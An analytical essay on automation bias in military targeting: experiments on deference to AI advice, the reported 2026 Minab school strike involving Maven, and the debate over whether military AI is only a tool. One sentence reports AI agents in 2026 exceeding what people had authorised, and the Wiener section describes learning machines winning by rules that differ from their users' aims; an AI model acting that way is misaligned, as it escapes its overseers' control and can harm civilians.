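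The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of the Patriot's engagements were against allied aircraft and called this rate unacceptable. That figure fits nine missiles and two aircraft, or two of eleven engagements. Measured against all 41,000 flights, two shootings is a rate of about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

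According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions. That would have helped these crews only if they also had more practice and better information, since the false track was most of what they knew about the aircraft.

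| | What the system showed | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet warning, 1983** | Five American missiles | A false alarm | There were no missiles |
| **USS Vincennes, 1988** | A climbing aircraft, with an F-14 label that the crew had entered | A fighter descending to attack | It was a climbing airliner |
| **Patriot, 2003** | Two incoming missiles | Two incoming missiles | They were allied aircraft |

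These incidents are famous because of how they ended or nearly ended, so they are not evidence of how often people wrongly side with a machine.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who searches only the parts of an image that the software has marked will miss a tank that the software missed.

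*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study of errors of commission. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They say the Patriot operators complied even though they had noticed some displays were wrong, which would make theirs a strong case. The Defense Science Board is more cautious and says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes. The distinction matters because a clearer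 display may help someone who hasn't looked at the evidence, but it won't do much for someone who has seen it and still trusts the computer more.

Both forms of automation bias require that the person had access to contrary evidence and a fair chance to use it, so an operator with an impossible workload isn't biased. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore regard hurried approvals of Lavender's suggestions as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. This strict definition usefully directs attention to whoever set the pace. It also makes automation bias hard to prove in a real war, because outsiders rarely know what else was on the operator's screen.

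Algorithm aversion is the mistake of rejecting a machine's output when it should be followed, the opposite of trusting the machine too much. People often do this after seeing an algorithm make an error, even if it still performs better than they do. The same officer can make both mistakes, perhaps trusting a new system too much until its first bad error and too little afterwards.

Following a machine against one's own opinion is sometimes the right decision. Suppose an officer can tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones 80% of the time, a machine can do so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the officer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, while the officer is right and the machine wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The machine is therefore right in 18 out of every 26 disagreements, or 69%, and the officer should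 normally follow it. But if the enemy repaints its aircraft and the machine's accuracy falls to 60% while the officer's stays at 80%, the machine is right in only 27% of disagreements. An officer who keeps deferring to it then shows automation bias, although his behaviour hasn't changed.

Accurate machines can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more of these errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one. Experience doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow wrong advice, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices.

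### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how ordinary people respond to a machine's advice by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

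After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the five harder rounds one of the three features was completely invisible. In most rounds, after the participant answered, a team member offered an opinion, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

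Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People in the middle of the range were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The differences are modest, and relatively few people had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both quiz questions about AI completely right.

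Confidence also affected whether people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training.

Most of these results measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so most had little accuracy to lose by switching. The study has some evidence about accuracy among people who had done badly in practice. When advice led them to change an answer, they changed it for the better about 50% of the time if they had little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot. Knowing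 about AI seems to have helped them recognise good advice.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, who could earn a little extra credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

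The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the visible features against a guide. Civilians changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

These percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials with right advice, which couldn't mislead anyone. If half of the advice was wrong, the civilians received wrong advice in about 796 trials and followed it in 143 (18%), while the cadets received it in about 258 and followed it in 20 (8%). Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rates were almost the same, at 18.2% for civilians (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for cadets (4.4%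 to 12.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The actual explanation is less clear, though skill may play a part. The cadets scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, and a person who can see that the wing is wrong has a good reason to ignore the algorithm. The model adjusts for practice scores and shows no significant effect, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

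Better skills also gave the cadets more chances to be misled, because wrong advice can only do harm when the first answer is right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the civilians started with about 414 right answers and abandoned 35% of them, while the cadets started with about 199 and abandoned 10%. This estimate is rough, since time pressure probably made everyone's first answers worse, but it suggests that the real difference in resistance to bad advice may be larger than the published one.

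The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still knew little about AI. But chatbots became popular in those three years, and many students saw them give false answers in a confident tone. Since neither group was tested in both years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from the effect of West Point. The cadets also all came from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. A better comparison would test students at ordinary American universities in the same month as the cadets. The results are compatible with military education helping, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

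The researchers also conclude that the cadets are better "calibrated", meaning that their trust more closely matches a system's reliability. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Trusting a tested system more is sensible in real life, but the cadets were responding to a description, and a manufacturer could describe a bad product in the same way.

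The evidence on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45.1% of civilian trials and 44.4% of cadet trials, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. They counted it whenever someone received right advice and didn't switch. But their totals are close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. If half of the advice was right, the civilians "rejected" it in 718 of about 796 trials, or 90%. Distrust alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate, which would make more sense if many of these people had agreed with the algorithm all along. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

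The test didn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Each participant was also alone in front of a picture, with nobody's life at stake. On the Vincennes, the pressure came partly from colleagues shouting reports.

### Advice about whether to kill

An experiment with a more violent scenario produced much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants in a simulated drone mission to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their performance worsened substantially. Someone who always follows random advice on a question with two answers will be right only half the time, even if their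 own judgement is usually right.

Showing the robot on a screen instead of in the room made no difference, and a more humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive. Participants also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A machine can therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, by making a person who is already wrong too confident to reconsider.

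The task probably explains much of the difference from the West Point results. Holbrook's participants saw the pictures only briefly and could not go back to check them, whereas the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. People who can't check their own answer have little evidence with which to challenge the machine's. Holbrook's participants weren't soldiers and knew that nobody would die, so the experiment can't show how often a trained crew would defer to the machine. But some military work is more like judging a blurred picture in a few seconds than comparing a clear one with a guide.

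### How many errors a reviewer catches

Armed forces often answer worries about bad nominations by pointing out that a person reviews each one. The value of this review depends on how many errors the person catches. If a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer approves all 900 correct ones, the review improves the list only by the number of wrong targets the reviewer rejects.

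| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catches 80% of errors** | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| **Catches 30% of errors** | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
| **Sees only the same faulty records** | Perhaps none | Up to 100 | Up to 10% |

All three processes have a human in the loop, and all three produce a signature for every target.

One person would need just under six hours to review 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each, and 167 hours at ten minutes each. If Maven produces 1,000 recommendations an hour, as the head of the agency that oversaw it claimed, six people could keep up at 20 seconds each, but ten-minute reviews would require 167 people working at once. The number of reviewers on duty is therefore one clue to whether a force relies on Maven too much.

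More time helps little if the reviewer only rereads the records behind the nomination. If those records link a man to an armed group through a phone he sold last year, the reviewer needs new evidence to discover the mistake, such as a recent photograph, a different informant, or a call in which someone else answers the phone.

Adding reviewers has the same limitation. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from false records and 40 from software misreading accurate ones. A reviewer who sees only the records can detect only the misreadings, and one who catches 80% of those finds 32. A second, equally good reviewer finds about six of the remaining eight. About 62 errors still get through, and a third reviewer could remove at most two of them. One new source that exposed half of the false records would catch 30.

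A more accurate machine can lead to more mistakes if people check it less carefully. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of 100 errors lets 20 through. If engineers halve the errors to 50 but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30%, 35 get through. These numbers are invented, but Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect the reviewer to relax.

Reviewers can also reject too many correct nominations. One who catches 80 of the 100 errors but also rejects a tenth of the 900 correct nominations loses 90 real targets. If approving a wrong target is nine times as bad as losing a right one, this reviewer does far more good than harm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the army would do slightly better without the reviewer.

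An army could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the machine's nominations in an exercise and counting how many they catch. It would also have to count the correct nominations they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

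## The Minab school strike: one decision spread across people and software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and an American target record still listed the school site as an IRGC facility. The record was years out of date, but the strike went ahead after several human reviews of it. No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. Staff entered the old record into Maven, which returned the site as a recommended target, and people approved it.

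The Pentagon had not published its investigation when the main accounts of the strike appeared, so nearly everything known about the decision comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report that draws on officials involved in the investigation. CNN's account relies on three people familiar with the matter. Many other articles repeat one of these two, so they add little independent support. The sources may also want to shift the blame, since analysts and commanders have reason to blame each other, and commanders may also blame the software.

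Casualty counts differ too. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, found the names of 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Other reports give 168 as the total, which may explain part of the difference. In April a local prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156.

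### Eight steps to the strike

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the published accounts. It is not a finding of the Pentagon's investigation.

| Step | Who or what acted | Would acting differently have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| **The school stays listed as a military site** | Defense Intelligence Agency | Almost certainly |
| **A 2019 note about changes goes into a separate system** | An analyst, and whoever left the systems unconnected | Probably |
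| **Leaders order a very large first-day assault** | Trump administration and Pentagon leaders | Possibly |
| **The site becomes a recommended first-day target** | Maven, using a record that staff supplied | Possibly |
| **Staff prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours** | Central Command, using Maven | Probably not, if they had spent the extra time on the same work |
| **Staff expect Maven to flag old data** | Central Command | Probably, if they had checked recent images themselves |
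| **No specialist reviews the risk to civilians** | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut the teams, and planners who left them out | Quite possibly |
| **The site goes on the strike list** | Senior commanders | Certainly, if they had refused it |

### The old record and the lost note

The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the Pentagon's database of potential targets, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

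In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share a compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard, according to CNN findings relayed by China's Xinhua news agency in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Anyone who compared new pictures with old ones, or searched for the address online, would have had good reason to question the label.

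Correcting the label would almost certainly have saved the school, because planners wanted to hit the IRGC's navy and no account gives any other reason for attacking this building.

In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a slightly different version from CNN, in which a surveillance tool picked up the changes. In both versions, the information never reached the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that analysts reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

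The accounts don't show whether the 2019 analyst had a way to correct the record, or was supposed to tell the people who could. Connecting the two systems would probably have helped, but only if the note had changed the label or been shown to someone choosing targets, because one note among thousands is easy to miss.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets.

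Analysts could not update every record in time. Aydogan reports that they started with mobile targets and the sites that posed the greatest threat, and left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unchecked. This order made sense for protecting American forces, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but much less sense for protecting civilians. The spot a launcher has left may be empty, while a building that has changed use may now be a school with people inside.

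Analysts may have been able to check the fixed sites as well. If comparing old and new images takes an hour per site, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in two and a half eight-hour days. The real figures are not public, and the analysts had other urgent work. But a force that can't spare the time to check every site can instead attack fewer sites on the first day.

A smaller assault might only have postponed the strike on the school, since the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. A delay would have saved the children only if somebody had used the time to look at recent pictures, or if the school had closed in the meantime. The strike came on a Saturday, the start of Iran's working week. The school was already sending its pupils home because war had begun, but many parents told reporters they'd had half an hour's notice or less, according to Airwars.

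### Maven and the missing flag

The Los Angeles Times reports that the site entered Maven with its old label and came out among the recommended first-day targets. The newspaper does not explain how Maven ranked the site, or whether the software compared the record with a recent image. Such a comparison might have exposed the mistake if Maven had a recent image and a program able to interpret it, but the software could not have found the error from the old record alone.

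In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Whether that speed caused the disaster depends on what staff used to do in those hours. Part of their work was to assess whether each target fitted the aims of the operation. More time on that question would not have saved the school, because the building was labelled as an IRGC naval facility and so fitted an attack on the IRGC's navy. A few minutes spent checking a recent photograph might have saved it.

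Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the investigation, who did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contracts don't provide for.

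Expecting a warning is dangerous because a screen with no warning looks the same whether the software checked a record and found no problem or never checked it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label. A program that finds 80% of such mistakes leaves four among the targets it hasn't flagged, while a program that doesn't look for them leaves all 20. Staff who believed they had the first program but had the second would be about five times as likely to approve a wrong target as they thought.

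According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN reported that two Pentagon databases, an older one called MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, already contained warnings about old records, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. This differs from Bloomberg's account, in which staff relied on a warning that never came.

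Both accounts could be true if the databases contained warnings that Maven did not display, or if commanders saw warnings that junior staff did not. In the first case, a connection between two programs failed, or nobody built one. In the second, the software worked as staff expected and people overruled it. No public account describes what was on the screen, so it is unclear how much of the mistake was due to reliance on Maven.

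After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that such checks were technically possible within months, though it is not an admission of fault. Nobody has published how many errors the checks find, how many they miss or how many correct targets they flag by mistake. The number of missed errors matters a great deal because the checks give staff a better reason to trust targets that Maven does not flag.

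### The reviews and the approval

After Maven, a target normally passes to people. The whole process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, among others, according to the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express reported that reviewers in this case remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. One possible explanation, from Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, is that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared recent images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

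Extra reviewers add little protection when they all rely on the same database for the target's label. If the database labels a school as a naval base, a lawyer can check whether the law permits an attack on a naval base without learning that the target is a school.

After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to help prevent harm to civilians, and these teams might have asked a different question. Their job included mapping civilian life around a target, estimating how many people would be there and proposing safer ways to attack. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. The cuts reduced the staff from about 200 people to fewer than 20, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts.

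No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

A specialist checking for civilians near the base would have had a fair chance of preventing civilian harm, because they would have found a school on the same block and had to work out which building it was. Even a specialist who accepted the military label might have suggested attacking at night, when a neighbouring school would be empty, although the need for surprise on the first day of a war would have limited the choice of time. One person could not have checked 1,000 targets. Ten people would still have had 100 each, but they could have started with fixed sites in towns.

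As the last step, a senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list, according to Harici, a Turkish outlet that relays CNN's report. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command were responsible for checking the data they received but sometimes skip this step when events move fast. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

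How bad this decision was depends partly on how many records carried a warning. If 600 of 1,000 records did, and 20 of those 600 were wrong, an officer who rejected every flagged target would have lost 580 correct ones. He might reasonably have refused, but he could still have ordered a quick look at recent images of the flagged buildings in towns and removed any that nobody had time to examine. If only 30 records carried a warning, he would have had almost no excuse for ignoring the warnings.

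### What the language model did

Reports disagree about the role of Claude, a language model that Maven has used. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude became part of Maven in late 2024 and that the combined system can generate and rank lists of targets. Military Times claims that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, but names no source. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, instead attributes "hundreds" of coordinates to Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

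None of these reports shows that the model processed the school's record. It could have ranked the site, summarised its file for an officer, or played no part. This matters because a summary that left out the age of the intelligence would have made the mistake harder to notice. The military could settle the question with a log of what the model received and wrote, if one exists.

The label identifying the school as a naval facility came from a database, and no account suggests that image recognition made the mistake. Military Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But even a perfect image classifier would have made no difference unless someone had used it to check the label.

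### Human error, software or organisation

Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly flew to the coordinates it received, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. The physical evidence fits his account. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, initial investigations show a precision strike aimed at the school itself, not a stray hit from an attack on the base. The wrong label was also years old by the time of the strike. Its age explains why the record was wrong, but not why so many people used it without checking.

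The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg gave more weight to reliance on AI. Their best evidence is that staff expected Maven to find old data. That evidence is weaker because no one has reported what those staff did before they had Maven. If they used to compare images themselves and then stopped, the software changed their behaviour for the worse. If they had never compared images, they might have made the same mistake with paper files.

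Maven could also have contributed without making any error itself, by letting the military prepare more targets. If 2% of the target records are wrong, a force that can prepare 100 targets for the first day will attack about two wrong ones. With software that lets it prepare 1,000, it will attack about 20. It is impossible to tell from the published accounts whether Minab would have been on a shorter list.

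Organisational failure explains the strike best because it accounts for what the other two explanations leave out. The databases weren't connected, leaders demanded more targets than analysts could check, and most of the specialists in civilian harm were gone. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers. But according to the published accounts, identifiable officials chose to cut the teams, leave the remaining staff out of planning and set aside warnings. Other people in the same jobs could have chosen differently, and calling the strike an organisational failure can obscure these individual decisions.

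### What the United Nations and Washington say

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had broken its duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence", and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission identified. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the mission as calling the strike an attack directed at a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports a finding of indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not binding.

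CNN's account supports the claim about negligence more than Bloomberg's does. Commanders who saw a warning that a record was years old, and approved the target anyway to save time, knowingly put whoever was in the building at risk. Reviewers who believed a false label that was presented as certain look merely careless by comparison.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Lowell reported in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that President Donald Trump first blamed Iran based on an early intelligence assessment that officials almost immediately dismissed. In July, Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. A White House official said that "the United States does not target civilians". Zee News reported in *Did AI and preventable intelligence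 errors cause the Minab school strike* that a spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, responded to the UN's findings by saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. His view agrees with the reporting, but it is his own assessment, and it does not establish how much that person knew about the building.

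An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's report in April. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. The Army has since briefed bereaved families on a different investigation, which covers an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News describes that investigation in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

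Cohen also reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the standard review after a major strike, in which intelligence analysts re-examine all the images and other evidence. His sources called this unprecedented. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, and that it needed people who had played no part in the strike. This is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out these reviews and also supplied the outdated record. But the investigation is a poor substitute for the review as long as the people still choosing targets in Iran can't read it, and Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers had access.

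## Whether military AI is only a tool

The tool view holds that military AI is only a tool and that every decision made with it belongs to the user. Admiral Cooper treats software like Maven this way when he says that people keep the final authority over what to attack. The view is partly right, because machines have no intentions and people should answer for how they use them. But software can produce results that nobody decided on, and it may also change what the user notices and wants.

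### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought people might understand what a machine was doing only after the damage was done, just as a driver can hit a wall before he has time to react. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and correct it.

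Wiener used game-playing programs as an example, including IBM's checkers program. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Suppose it starts with 10 points for a captured piece and 1 for each extra square it can move to. A move that wins a piece but loses six squares scores 10 − 6 = 4, which beats a move that gains three squares and scores 3. If the program later raises the weight of a square to 2, the capture scores −2 and the other move scores 6. The programmer chose both factors but not the weight that decided the move. Wiener reported that such programs could clearly outplay their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours.

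A stop button doesn't solve this problem, because people also need to know when to press it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. The Patriot crews of 2003 were similar, since most of what they knew about the approaching aircraft came from the false track on their screens.

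Wiener also expected that armies would use learning machines in nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win under those rules even if the country did not survive. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In general, he expected bad results whenever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work together without fully communicating their purpose.

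Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned in this way, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it "does not possess a will", according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The press had presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would take control of mankind, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

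Samuel was right about the will, but most of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having one. In 1952, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines came from human "stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes this passage to explain why Wiener was complacent about computers in 1952, and says that Wiener didn't foresee how much they would improve. But Samuel also calls Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession". Wiener did invite the criticism about the will in 1960, because he compared machines to slaves, who have wills, when he wrote of clever Greek slaves dominating their Roman masters.

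Samuel's own results are awkward for his claim that a machine's apparent intentions all come from the programmer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reports that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it, starting with only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose correct weights were unknown. Samuel intended the program to win, but he can't have intended particular weights that he didn't know. At most he intended it to use whatever weights worked. Leaving the weights open was harmless in checkers, because he only wanted the program to win. But an army that uses software to find people who resemble known militants may care a great deal about which resemblances the software uses.

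### Three claims in the tool view

The tool view combines three claims: machines have no intentions, people should answer for how they use machines, and a machine does only what its user decided. The last claim can be false even if the other two are true.

Suppose an officer launches an autonomous anti-tank weapon in a snowy valley. Nobody noticed that most of the vehicles on snow in its training pictures were tanks, and the weapon classifies a snowplough as a tank and destroys it. The weapon had no intentions. The officer may still have to answer for the attack, especially if he never asked how well the weapon worked in snow, but neither he nor the engineers decided to destroy a snowplough. People are often held responsible for harm they didn't decide to cause. For example, a landlord may have to pay when a loose tile falls off his roof and injures someone.

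A decision-support system leaves the decision to attack to a person, so it is easier to say that the user decided. But a person can decide to attack a building without knowing what it is. At Minab, officers decided to attack a building listed in their records as an IRGC facility. The building was a school, and no published account suggests that anyone decided to attack a school. A human can therefore make the final decision without anyone having decided on what actually happened.

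In 2026 some AI agents went beyond what people had authorised. This counts against the claim that machines do only what their users decide, but it doesn't show that the agents had intentions of their own or excuse the people who deployed them.

### Who calls it a tool, and why

The Israeli army describes its targeting systems as tools for analysts, and American commanders and Palantir say much the same about Maven. All of them have an interest in saying so. An army that admitted its software chose targets would have trouble showing that its officers had made the judgements the law requires, and a company would rather have its customers take the blame for a bad strike.

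It also makes sense to insist that AI is a tool, because this stops officers from blaming the computer. Wood (2026) avoids saying that machines "decide" or "act" because he thinks these words wrongly suggest that a machine is an agent. He holds that machines only carry out processes, either fixed or partly based on probabilities.

Some scholars defend a broader version of the tool view, in which a machine's output comes from human choices, though not necessarily the user's. Kevin Jon Heller says that autonomous weapons only follow targeting rules that people have programmed. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, reports that the ethicist Deane Baker objects to the idea that armies "cede" or "delegate" the decision to kill. He argues that the weapons reflect the intent of the people who choose to use them. The broader view is easier to defend than the claim that the user decided everything,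 since people do choose the data, the threshold and the place of use.

But human choices alone can produce a result that nobody chose. Voters each decide how to vote, yet an election may produce a hung parliament that none of them wanted. Similarly, an engineer may decide that frequent changes of phone are suspicious, an officer may lower the threshold, a clerk may enter an old address, and a commander may tell the reviewers to hurry. All four choices may contribute to the death of a man whom none of the four people had in mind.

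Renic and Schwarz call Baker's and Heller's observations "true but incomplete". They point out that engineers both program and train these systems, and that much of the calculation happens without supervision. Updates make a system harder to verify. The systems also improve by making errors, which may kill people in war. Renic and Schwarz quote the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who argues that an army has delegated legal and ethical judgement if it designs a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control.

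Heller could correctly reply that the army itself decided to delegate. But a manager who lets her deputy hire someone has also decided to delegate, and although she is still answerable for her choice of deputy, she didn't decide who got the job.

### Moral de-skilling

The tool view usually assumes that a user knows what he wants before he picks up the tool. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that military software changes what its users see, how they act and eventually how well they can reason about right and wrong.

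The screen shows only facts that someone has turned into data. It also encourages people to act. A red symbol on a phone makes its owner want to open the message, and Schwarz cites research showing that designers often build interfaces to prompt action. She thinks a military screen could work similarly. It might, for example, highlight a new target but show nothing when there is a good reason to wait.

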